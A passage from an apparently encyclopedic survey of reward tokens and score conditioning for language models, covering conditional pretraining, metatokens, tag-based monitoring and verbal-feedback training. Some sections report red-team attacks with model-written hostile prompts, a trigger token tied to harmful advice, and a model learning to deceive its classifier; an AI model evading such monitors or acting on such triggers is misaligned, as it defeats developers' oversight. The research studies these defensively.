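# Representing goals for language models with reward tokens and score conditioning

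## How a score in the input steers a language model

Score conditioning steers a language model by putting a desired score in its input. Developers first train the model on text that carries scores, for instance a marker meaning "good" before each polite sentence and a marker meaning "bad" before each insult. The model learns what sort of text follows each marker. Someone who wants polite text then puts the "good" marker at the start of the input, and the model continues from there.

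Such a marker is a control token, a symbol in a model's input that marks a property of the text that follows. A reward token is a control token that stands for a score. It represents the developers' goal in a single symbol, which covers everything the scores measure. Researchers disagree about how much of the goal that symbol preserves, but they largely agree on how reward tokens work.

### Prediction, prompts and scores

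A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes how probable each possible next token is, and training adjusts the network so that the token which really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these predictions:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

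The model writes by drawing a next token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Next-token prediction is still the dominant objective in pretraining, the long first phase of training on very large amounts of text. *RLP* (2025) acknowledges this, although it proposes changing that phase.

A language model conditions its output on everything in the input, so its answers to a prompt x follow the distribution p(y | x). *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of how a label can steer this output. Suppose a model is trained on unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reddit. At every token, it has to infer the source from the preceding words, and its prediction is a mixture of what would come next on each site, weighted by that estimate. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt shift the estimate, and the model continues in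 Reddit style. If every training document had its source in the input, the model would not need to infer it, and whoever set the label would control the style. Scores work the same way for quality. Without them, a model trained on a mix of good and bad text infers from the prompt which kind it is continuing.

The scores come from a labeller, which can be a person, a classifier, a program or another network. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal data and a program that checks the style of Python code. The model learns about the developers' goal only through the labeller's scores, so any errors in those scores carry over into the tokens.

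The usual way to use such scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response to a given prompt as a single number. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. PPO, long the standard algorithm, needs another network to estimate the expected score. A newer algorithm, GRPO, does without that network by comparing each response with others to the same prompt, as Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *RC-GRPO*. Some related methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups all of these methods under preference fine-tuning. RLHF aims to maximise the expected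 score. Doing this naively can produce degenerate or monotonous text that exploits the reward model's errors, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the base distribution (what it would write with no score in its input). This penalty makes RLHF more similar to score conditioning than it first appears.

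### The recipe

Conditional training uses the same kind of scores without a reinforcement learning algorithm. It goes in this order:

1. Collect text. Web documents, human answers and the model's own samples all serve. Bad text stays in the collection, because the model needs examples of both kinds to learn the difference.
2. Score it. The labeller gives a number or a verdict to each document, sentence or response.
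3. Turn the scores into tokens. In the simplest version everything above a threshold gets "good" and everything else gets "bad".
4. Put each token before the text it describes. The order matters because the model predicts from left to right. With the token at the end, the model would learn to rate text it has just read; with the token at the front, it learns to write text that fits a rating.
5. Train as usual. The loss is the ordinary one for next-token prediction, now with the label in view. The score never enters it as a quantity to push up.
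6. Ask for the high score when generating, by putting "good" after the prompt or in front of it, wherever it stood in training.

Developers can stop after one round of training or repeat the process. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) repeats it. The model writes new samples with the top reward token in its input, the labeller scores them, and training resumes with these samples added to the pool. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) applies the same loop to a robot model. The robot attempts its tasks, a second network learns to estimate how well each attempt is going, and an indicator based on that estimate goes into the model's input for the next round of training.

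A small refinement is to leave the label off part of the data, so that the model keeps its original ability to imitate while it learns to favour actions with a positive label. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does this to train humanoid robots for shops.

### The conditioning rule

A model that had learned its labelled data perfectly would obey Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{high}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{high} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{high} \mid x)}$$

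Here x is the prompt, y is a possible response, and "high" is the event that the labeller gives a high score. The left-hand side is the probability that the model writes y when the input contains the prompt and the high-score token. The base distribution p(y | x) is the probability of y with no score in the input, and p(high | x, y) is the probability that the labeller would give y a high score. The divisor p(high | x) is the probability that a response drawn from the base distribution gets a high score. It equals the sum of p(y | x) p(high | x, y) over all responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

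Conditioning on a good score scales each response's base probability up or down according to how well that response tends to score. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the model gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The human labellers, who do not always agree, rate A good with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.9.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of "good" | Product | Asked for "good" | Asked for "bad" | Maximiser |
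|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Share rated good | 43% | | | 60% | 30% | 90% |

The products add up to 0.43, so people like 43% of what the base model writes. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives the column for "good". In that column, C's share is double what it was in the base model and A's is less than half, and people would like about 60% of the answers. A maximiser with no KL penalty would give C every time, and people would like 90% of its answers.

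A model asked for good answers still gives A, the worst one, almost a quarter of the time because the token stands for "an answer that got a good rating", not "the best answer", and some of the answers with good ratings were A. This doesn't happen when the labeller always gives the same answer the same rating. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) points out that for a wish such as "contains no profanity", the labeller could look for words on a blacklist. Then p(high | x, y) is always 0 or 1, and conditioning works as a filter that removes the texts that fail and keeps the relative proportions of those that pass, so every answer would pass a second check.

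The model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply the rule at every step. Each candidate token's weight is its base probability times the probability that a text beginning with the tokens so far and that candidate has the wanted attribute. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning* computes the second probability separately while the model writes. A model that has had conditional training doesn't need this separate computation, because its predictions after "good" already include the adjustment.

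An exponent on the second factor can set the strength of the steering. Squaring the factor in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.08, 0.29 and 0.63 and raises the share of good answers to 73%. Higher powers approach the maximiser. *ROVE* (2026), another method for humanoid robots, applies such an exponent by predicting the robot's movement once under the positive label and once under the negative one. It then starts from the negative prediction and moves towards the positive one, or past it, by an adjustable amount. Repeating the recipe has a similar effect. If a second round of training used only what the model wrote when asked for "good", scored by the same people, asking for "good" again would give exactly the squared figures.

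All of this assumes a perfect learner. Ordinary training on labelled text does not enforce the rule. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this gap in SteerLM, an earlier method that conditions on scores for attributes of a response. The paper's revised method uses a separate scorer to calculate the target distribution, then trains the language model to approximate it.

### Where the idea came from

Score conditioning has two lines of ancestry, one in text generation and one in reinforcement learning for agents.

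*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model at Salesforce Research on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code. Most codes came from structure already in the data, such as its source (Wikipedia or Amazon reviews), the name of a Reddit forum, or the web address of a news article. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a stabbing under the code for horror stories and wrote a positive review under the code for reviews. Some codes were scores. After the code for reviews, "Rating: 5.0" led to praise for a hair product and "Rating: 1.0" led to complaints about a flimsy phone case. The scores in the training data came from customers rating their own purchases.

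Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to infer the code from the text. Their model gives the probability of a text under each code, so they could compute which code best explains it. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the best match was the code for a legal advice forum. A model that can generate text for a given label can therefore also serve as a rough classifier for that label.

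The work on agents began as an alternative to standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn to predict the rewards an agent receives as it acts in a game or a robot body, then use those predictions to choose actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the agent the reward as an input, in a command to "get so much reward within so much time." The training data come from the agent's past behaviour. Whatever it did between two moments was a correct way to get the reward it received in that interval, so every pair of moments provides a command and a matching demonstration. One run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million of them. The agent then receives more ambitious commands, such as twice the largest reward it has ever collected, in the hope that it will generalise.

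Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at nearly the same method and explained that poor attempts are useful because even a mediocre attempt is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre score. Their agent draws a target score, acts, relabels what it did with the score it actually got, and trains on the result. They derived the procedure by maximising the expected return (the total reward over an attempt) while keeping the agent close to the behaviour in its data. In the solution, the link between returns and behaviour stays as it was in the data, and only the choice of target changes, with high returns becoming exponentially more likely targets. On this account, the network learns what every level of performance looks like, and the improvement comes from choosing higher targets. Their network did much better when its design kept it from ignoring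 the target, but they reported a significant gap between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) connected research on agents to language modelling. They wrote an agent's history as a sequence, recording at each step the return-to-go (the sum of rewards still to come), the state of the world and the action. They then trained a GPT-type network, the design behind many language models, to predict the actions. To use the model, an operator sets the first return-to-go to the desired total, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent receives it. This is return-conditioned learning, which is score conditioning for agents. In one example, the agent must find the shortest path through a graph and loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. The training data were random walks, with no expert examples.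 When the return-to-go was set to the highest possible value at each node, the model produced shortest paths, because the random walks contained pieces of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simplified the method in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. They argue that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action. Their version drops the earlier ones, needs less computation and performs better.

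Lu and colleagues then combined these two lines of work for text in *Quark*. *Quark* uses learned codes, as in CTRL, puts the desired reward in the input, as in Decision Transformer, and applies a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

### The forms a score can take

The simplest form is a binary token, which suits tasks that end in success or failure. The tool-using agents of Zhong and colleagues, for example, use two special tokens, one for high reward and one for low. Converting finer-grained scores to a binary token requires a threshold. *ROVE* sets it at the 70th percentile, so that three actions in ten count as positive, while *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* aims for four in ten and counts every human correction as positive regardless of its estimated value. A stricter threshold makes the positive label more selective but leaves fewer positive examples to learn from. With any threshold, a response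 that barely passes gets the same label as an excellent one.

Binned tokens keep more information about the score. *Quark* sorts its pool of samples by score, cuts it into equal groups (five in the experiments on toxicity and sentiment) and gives each group its own token. The tokens are relative to the current pool, so with five groups the top one means "among the best fifth". As the model improves and better samples enter the pool, a text that once had the top token can drop to a lower group.

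A score can also be written in the input as a number in ordinary text, as with CTRL's star ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses values from 0 to 4 for several attributes of a response, so that a user can ask for different levels of each. Unlike a newly added special token, which starts with no meaning, text such as "Rating: 5.0" draws on what the model has already learned about ratings, which may help or interfere.

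A continuous score enters the model without being converted into a token from its vocabulary. Decision Transformer passes the return through a learned linear layer, which turns it into a vector of the same size as the network's token vectors. A forum post, *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, offers code that does the same for the language model GPT-2. It gives two reasons to prefer a continuous input. Binning discards information, and a continuous input lets a user ask for a score of 2 when the best in training was 1. Binned tokens don't allow this because no token represents a score above the top bin. The post leaves open whether either advantage improves the text.

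The input can also specify properties other than quality. Castillo and colleagues condition their 3-billion-parameter model on 844 features of the coming text, and the user can mark each feature as wanted or unwanted, or leave it open. A separate part of the network processes these marks, and the text being written cannot alter them.

### Three views and four questions

Views differ on how developers should use reward tokens. One is that a learned score token is enough to steer a language model if developers train the model with it, preferably from early on, and then request a high score. Another is that developers should state the goal in words, because a language model already understands words and a score alone leaves out the reasons for the judgment. Others give reward tokens a supporting role and rely on reward maximisation to shape the final behaviour. Zhong and colleagues, for example,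 use the tokens to make an agent produce strong and weak attempts on demand, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm has differences to learn from.

Much of this disagreement is about what the model learns to associate with the token. The labeller's scores correlate with many features of a text, such as its length, tone or topic, and the model might associate the token with any of them. Another question is whether asking for a high score produces text that earns one, especially when the requested score is higher than any in the training data. There is also a dispute about flawed scores. If the labeller wrongly favours answer C, a maximiser gives C every time and a conditioned model gives it 42% of the time, but it is debatable how much of this difference remains once developers raise the exponent or repeat the recipe. It also matters whether the token still steers the model when a hostile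 prompt pushes the other way or after someone trains the model further.

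## The case for a learned score token

To keep a language model from writing insults, supporters of learned score tokens would rather label the insults in its training text than remove them, partly because filtering also throws away useful text.

Stricter filtering quickly removes much of the training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.2 from C4, a large collection of web pages, left 85% of the collection. A threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. About four-fifths of what the strictest filter removed had scored below 0.2, so most of the loss was text that the classifier scored as unlikely to be toxic. Korbak and colleagues add that less varied training data can make a model less robust and can amplify social biases. They wanted human preferences to shape pretraining without removing any text from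 the training set.

### Five ways to use a score in pretraining

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" (2023) compared labels with four other uses of the same scores. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. The thresholds were strict. A single detected item of personal information or a single breach of the style guide made a segment bad, as did a toxicity probability above about 0.06% in the toxicity task.

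| Method | What it does with bad text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Marks it "bad" and trains on it as usual | Least unwanted text on two tasks, second least on Python style; little loss of ability on most tests |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest | Best on Python style; largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other tasks |
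| Reward-weighted regression | Trains on it with a weight that shrinks exponentially as the score falls | Slight improvement, marked loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but compares the score with a learned estimate of what to expect | Slight improvement, marked loss of ability |

Conditional training used two new tokens, "good" and "bad". If a document consists of segments x¹ to xⁿ, and cⁱ is the token for segment xⁱ, the model learned to maximise

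$$\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The segments were single sentences or single lines of code. CTRL had put one control code in front of each training sequence, but Korbak and colleagues found that finer labels worked substantially better. If a long forum thread contains one insult among fifty harmless sentences and the whole thread gets a single label, the model learns either that the harmless sentences are bad or that the insult is good.

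They also left a random 1% of segments unlabelled. Text from other sources doesn't have these labels, and a model trained only on labelled text may handle it poorly. Leaving these segments unlabelled barely increased unwanted text and slightly improved general ability.

Because the formula includes the labels, the model learns to predict them too. During generation it could therefore produce "bad" after a borderline sentence and continue with text that fits that label. To prevent this, the researchers set the probability of "bad" to zero at every step. In the toxicity and personal information tasks they also blocked "good", so one token at the start had to steer the whole text. In the Python task they let the model repeat "good" before each line and deleted the markers afterwards.

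### What the labels achieved

The researchers generated 4,096 short texts with each model and scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one with labels, a thirteenfold reduction. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggested that more data would lower it further. The worst samples also improved.

The model trained with labels kept most of its general ability. The researchers measured this partly by how closely its output distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both this measure and the amount of unwanted text in any of the three tasks. After extra training for GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, the model with labels averaged 71.4 in the toxicity task and 72.5 in the personal information task, compared with 72.1 for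 the ordinary model in both. Its samples were somewhat less varied.

Code was the exception. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, every method that used scores trailed ordinary training by more than it did on the language tests. Only filtering caught up, and only with 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods. The scores didn't measure whether the code worked, so a tidy program that failed could still count as "good".

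The toxicity result is also limited because the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the samples. The thirteenfold reduction therefore shows that the model learned to avoid what this classifier flags, but the test would not detect any kind of insult that the classifier misses.

### Early labels against late ones

Korbak and colleagues' main argument was about timing. Developers usually pretrain a model on raw text and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, the researchers took ordinary models partway through training and switched them to labelled text, either at the halfway point for the remaining 1.66 billion tokens or at the nine-tenths point for the remaining 300 million or so.

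On personal information, the model trained with labels from the start finished with a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 for the one with labels for the last tenth. (The paper's text gives the last run as 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the size of the whole training set, and the setup allows only 300 million.) The paper says early labels were two to three times as effective as labels for the last tenth, but these scores give a factor of about 1.8. The gap on toxicity was also large.

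The comparison gives late labels a tenth of all training, which is far more than developers normally spend on correcting behaviour. But it also puts late labels at a disadvantage, because adding new tokens to a trained model temporarily reduced its general ability and increased the amount of unwanted text. The damage was visible for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the short run. Some of the advantage of early labels may therefore just reflect the disruption from adding new tokens late.

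The researchers tried RLHF, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because their results were not competitive with the other late methods. The experiments therefore show that early labels beat late labels in small models, but not that they beat RLHF done by a well-equipped laboratory.

### Ten rounds of attack

The same study used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to test the models against hostile prompts. For each attack, the researchers started with a pool of prompts and measured how much unwanted text each one drew from the target model. They then picked four, favoring the most successful, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing more. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times per model and task. They always put "good" before the hostile prompt when giving it to the target.

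Conditional training and filtering were the most robust to attack overall. On toxicity and personal information, the average score for the model with labels was up to ten times lower than for the ordinary model, even after ten rounds of attack. On personal information, the model with early labels took ten rounds to get as bad as a model with late labels was after one. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information.

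But the attacks kept improving. For every method, the amount of unwanted text rose from round to round, with no clear plateau by the tenth. The most successful individual prompts are also less flattering to the labels than the averages:

| Task | Ordinary model | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

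These are the average scores of the replies to the single worst prompt found for each model. The labels greatly reduced toxicity. On personal information, the model with labels scored worse than the ordinary one. Its worst prompt was a list of five email addresses, which the model presumably continued. The Python figures are harder to interpret because the score included the prompt, a row of assignments on one line, which was already bad style. Still, a "good" label at the start did not reliably outweigh a strong pattern in the text after it.

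### Larger models

Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that this worked well even though only a fraction of the pretraining data had tokens. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus and reviews how companies document theirs, found that Google's report gives too little detail about the method. We therefore know that Google thought the tokens worth using, but not how much they contributed.

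In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) trained models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, 67 times the size of Korbak's. They split the training text into pieces of 2,000 tokens and labelled some of them, either with a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" or with a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." In the version with sentences, about 65% of the pieces had no label. They then measured how often a model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 continuations of a prompt. With the non-toxic sentence in front of the prompt, the largest model did so 69.5% less often than an ordinary model, while filtering reduced the rate by 19.6%. In the smaller models, most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt had no label, so it came mainly from the label in the prompt rather than from a change in the model's default behavior.

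Some other NVIDIA results complicate the case. Scores with two decimal places reduced toxicity by only 7% in a small model, compared with 36% when all toxic pieces shared one value and all non-toxic pieces shared another. Each exact score presumably appears too rarely for the model to learn much about it. Sentences also reduced toxicity somewhat more than scores did, by an average of 61% compared with 54%. And the model trained on filtered text could detect biased and offensive language almost as well as the one trained on labelled toxic text. The filter replaced only the most toxic 4% of the pieces with clean text, so this result doesn't show what a strict filter would do, but it weakens the claim that a model has to train on bad text to recognise it.

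More recent work has tested the method on more than toxicity. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters on documents labelled with the web address each came from. The method is the same except that the label is an address rather than a score. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary training on a set of ten tests with a third less data. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of the text made toxic output several times less likely, and using a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, improved accuracy on commonsense questions by six percentage points.

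These results support both sides of the argument about learned tokens. After trying scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. An arbitrary symbol can do that as well as a meaningful name. But the made-up address had never appeared in training, so the model could only go by the words in it. Using such an address is closer to stating the goal in words.

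Models can also come to depend on labels. When every document in Gao's experiment had an address, the model did badly without one, and its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Leaving the labels out for the last tenth of training fixed this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, among models trained on artificial languages, those trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt, though the difference disappeared with longer prompts. Given these results, the 1% of unlabelled segments in Korbak's recipe looks small, although the researchers always included "good" in the input when they tested his models' output.

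Developers also have to choose the labels before pretraining, and if they later want a different one, they may have to start again. Castillo and colleagues designed their 3-billion-parameter model to address this problem. They took their 844 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into simpler parts, and chose them to cover as much of the training text as possible. A small additional network translates a one-sentence description of the wanted behaviour into a combination of these features, so developers can ask for behaviour that nobody had planned for.

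This model followed requests for particular concepts more strongly than a similar model, Pythia, did under any of four standard steering methods, including a plain prompt. The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller version with about 400 million parameters, which also followed such requests far more strongly than a conventional model of nearly the same size trained on the same data with the same recipe. But when Castillo and colleagues gave Pythia the same preparation, training it on their own examples of steered conversations with the concept described in the prompt, it expressed the concepts more strongly than their model did, at least when nobody was attacking it.

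The 3-billion-parameter model also scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a Pythia model with comparable training (35.0% against 38.6%). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating their data almost ten times, which they did to reduce labelling. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues had expected labelling to take little computing power because the labeller can be much smaller than the model. That is true of a toxicity classifier, but rich labels take much more. Other schemes need less than rich labels do, such as the harmfulness tags that *Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied to models with 1.7 billion parameters.

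### How much one token can mean

Ross Nordby, who writes about AI alignment under the name porby, thinks a single token can represent a complex goal because it only has to point to a meaning, just as a three-letter file name can refer to a file of any size. The meaning of "good" is stored in the weights of the whole network, which training has adjusted to respond to the token, so the token's size doesn't limit how complex the goal can be.

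Nordby's example is a prompt of 30,000 tokens that spells out in detail how a model should behave. Developers could run the model with this prompt, collect what it writes, and then train it to write the same things when the input contains a single new token instead. That token is a metatoken. In symbols, if P is the long prompt, m the metatoken and x whatever else is in the input, training looks for weights θ that minimise

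$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid P, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid m, x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model produces the same distribution of text with m as it did with P. Ordinary next-token training on the collected text pushes the divergence towards zero. Nordby suggests that developers could also combine metatokens, or distil a prompt made of several metatokens into a new one.

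The argument is right that even a two-valued token can have a very detailed meaning if the model sees enough examples. At roughly 25 tokens per sentence, Korbak's toxicity model trained on something like 130 million verdicts, and each gave it a little more information about where the boundary lies. But a metatoken gets its meaning from the conversations that developers happen to sample. If none of them is about medicine, nothing in the training ties the metatoken to the prompt's instructions on medical advice, and developers have to hope that the model generalises. The metatoken also reproduces the model's mistakes in following the prompt. Korbak's score token got its meaning from one small classifier, which produced all 130 million verdicts, and more verdicts would only have reproduced that classifier's judgement more exactly.

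Nordby sees this exactness as an advantage. In a comment on Roger Dearnaley's forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, he pointed out that harder training gives the model a finer grasp of what each token stands for, whereas people who worry about AI usually expect harder optimisation to drive a system further from what its developers meant. His optimism also rests on the idea that a model trained only to predict has no goals of its own. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried metatokens at any notable scale.

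A single score may not be able to represent what people want, however much information a token can hold. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats conditional training as a direct way of applying Bayes' rule to human preferences, but he lists the single score among the open problems. In two well-known RLHF projects he cites, pairs of human raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, so there may be no single verdict for the token to represent. He also does not present the token as sufficient by itself. He compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, with labels in pretraining at the bottom and fine-tuning, prompts and RLHF on top.

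### Many tags and a warning light

Dearnaley's proposal extends the method of Korbak and colleagues by replacing the single rating with many tags. Classifiers would tag passages throughout the pretraining set for behaviours, such as deceit, power-seeking, crime or anger, and for context, such as fiction or a high-stakes situation. Separate tags would let developers ask for niceness and correctness independently, which a summed score doesn't allow.

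During generation, a program would set the probability of the forbidden tags to zero, as Korbak and colleagues did with "bad". The list of forbidden tags could vary with the job. A customer service bot could never start an angry passage, but a model writing a novel could. Developers could also change the list halfway through a text, or make a tag less likely without banning it.

The program can record a tag's probability just before setting it to zero. If the probability of the deceit tag suddenly rises, the model is predicting that a deceitful passage comes next, perhaps because a user is trying to manipulate it. Dearnaley wants developers to monitor this probability token by token as a warning. This requires a model trained to predict its labels, as Korbak's models were. Gao and colleagues left the labels out of the loss because including them slightly hurt performance, and a model trained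 that way would not provide this warning. Castillo's model has a separate output that predicts the features of the next segment. It is meant to supply labels when the user gives none, but it could also provide warnings for all 844 features.

Dearnaley also thinks the labelling is easier than it sounds. A classifier for deceit would only need to detect it in text that people wrote on the internet in the past, when they had no reason to evade the classifier. Detection is harder when a classifier penalises a model's own output during training, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the classifier misses.

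He lists substantial difficulties with the method. It covers bad behaviour that people have already shown, or that the model recognises as similar, so it probably won't stop a superhuman system from inventing new kinds. Someone has to define the categories and build a classifier for each, which works only if their number is manageable. The tags impose sharp boundaries on things that vary by degree, though he suggests tags for different intensities. Classifiers are hard to secure against inputs designed to fool them, and the model's own understanding of the tags is also a classifier, so a skilled attacker could probably get past it. Every change to the tags requires new pretraining, which is slow and expensive, so he would test them in fine-tuning first.

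A reader of the post raised the further problem that anyone who obtains the weights of a model with a crime tag can use the tag to switch on criminal behaviour. Dearnaley agreed that publishing such a model would be unwise, and suggested distilling it into a version with the tag permanently off. Another reader objected that a model unable to write anything "bad" couldn't warn people about bad things. Dearnaley answered that the classifiers should tag lies but not truthful statements about someone else's lie. This is reasonable, but it requires much more judgement than the toxicity classifier in Korbak's experiments had.

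### A forbidden token in a large model

The closest thing to a large test of these ideas came in September 2026, when O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, published *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They gave a new token to a model with 120 billion parameters. They chose a new token because it has no earlier associations and developers can stop the model from ever generating it, reasons similar to Nordby's and Dearnaley's.

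The token stood for a special setting in which an AI may behave badly. The model learned this from about 300 million tokens of invented documents, which showed AIs misbehaving in that setting and explained that they behave well elsewhere. It therefore learned the token's meaning largely from descriptions, whereas Korbak's models had only labelled examples. The researchers then trained it to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, always with the token in its instructions. If the token worked, the model would associate the bad behaviour with the special setting and behave normally when the token was absent.

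The method partly worked. Without the token in the input, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same instructions but had not seen the documents. On tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Since the models differed only in whether they had seen the documents, the gap must come from the meaning the documents gave the token. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same training, such as answering in German.

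A description in ordinary words worked at least as well as the token. In that version, the instructions during training told the model to give harmful advice, and the researchers removed them for the test. The resulting model gave less harmful advice than the token-trained model, misbehaved about as much in other ways, and kept more of the harmless habits. Prompts that resembled the training instructions also brought back some of the token-trained model's bad behaviour, even without the token. The benefit did not carry over reliably to models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

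## The case for stating the goal in words

A language model has already learned what ordinary words mean from its training text, but it needs further training before a newly added token means anything to it. Some researchers therefore want developers to state the goal in words. They argue that a judgement in words contains more information than a score, and that a model needs less training to act on familiar words. So far the evidence is better for the second claim than for the first.

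### What a score leaves out

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, compare two critiques, one of a response that is correct but redundant and one of a response that is compact but full of typos. A labeller who has to give a number might give both responses 0.8. A model trained on these scores gets the same label for both and never learns what was wrong with either.

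Probability theory shows what this does to score conditioning. Suppose the labeller writes a critique c of each response y to a prompt x, and works out the score s from the critique alone. A perfect learner asked for the score s would then write from this distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, s) = \sum_{c \,:\, s(c) = s} p(c \mid x, s)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is how often the critique c is the reason for the score, and the second is the distribution of answers that receive c. Someone who asks for 0.8 gets a mixture of redundant answers and answers full of typos, with no way to choose between them. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 has eleven values, so it can carry at most about 3.5 bits, and a "good" or "bad" token can carry at most one.

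In practice, people ask for the top score rather than 0.8. The critiques behind a top score are all favourable, so the mixture contains only good answers. The information lost by reducing critiques to scores matters more during training, when few or no answers may deserve the top score. The redundant answer is an example of correctness and the one with typos is an example of compactness, but both score 0.8, so the scores alone don't distinguish these qualities. A model that sees the critiques could learn the two qualities separately and combine them on request.

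Luo and colleagues also object that feedback from real users is often mixed or unsure ("I'm not sure, maybe try again?"), so any score assigned to it is arbitrary. They add that scores are hard to compare across tasks. A model gets praise more easily on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task, and this skews training when it learns both together.

### The feedback-conditional policy

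Luo and colleagues call their alternative a feedback-conditional policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions). The method's first stage is steps 1 to 4, and its second stage repeats steps 5 and 6.

1. Sample responses. The starting model answers a large set of instructions.
2. Collect a critique of each response, from a person or from another model.
3. Put the critique in front of the instruction, between two new special tokens that mark where it begins and ends.
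4. Train by maximum likelihood, which is ordinary next-token training on the response with the critique and the instruction in view. Bad responses stay in, next to their bad critiques.
5. Generate under a wished-for critique. The input now contains praise that the response has yet to earn.
6. Relabel the results. The critic writes a fresh critique of each new response, and the model trains on the response together with the critique it really received.

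In step 4 the training looks for weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim p(y \mid x),\; c \sim p(c \mid x, y)}\; \big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Ideally, a model conditioned on a critique c follows the same rule as one conditioned on a reward token, with the critique in place of "high": p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(y | x) p(c | x, y). This distribution is also the optimum of a certain KL-penalised reward problem. Maximising that reward directly would require calculating the probability that the critic writes a particular critique, which nobody can do for a human critic. Maximum likelihood training avoids this calculation because it only needs examples of critiques.

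Step 6 handles outputs that don't meet the goal stated in the input. If the input says "correct and concise" and the model writes a wrong answer, the critic labels the answer wrong, and the model learns to associate that kind of answer with that kind of critique. *Quark* works the same way but uses reward tokens instead of sentences.

### How well it worked

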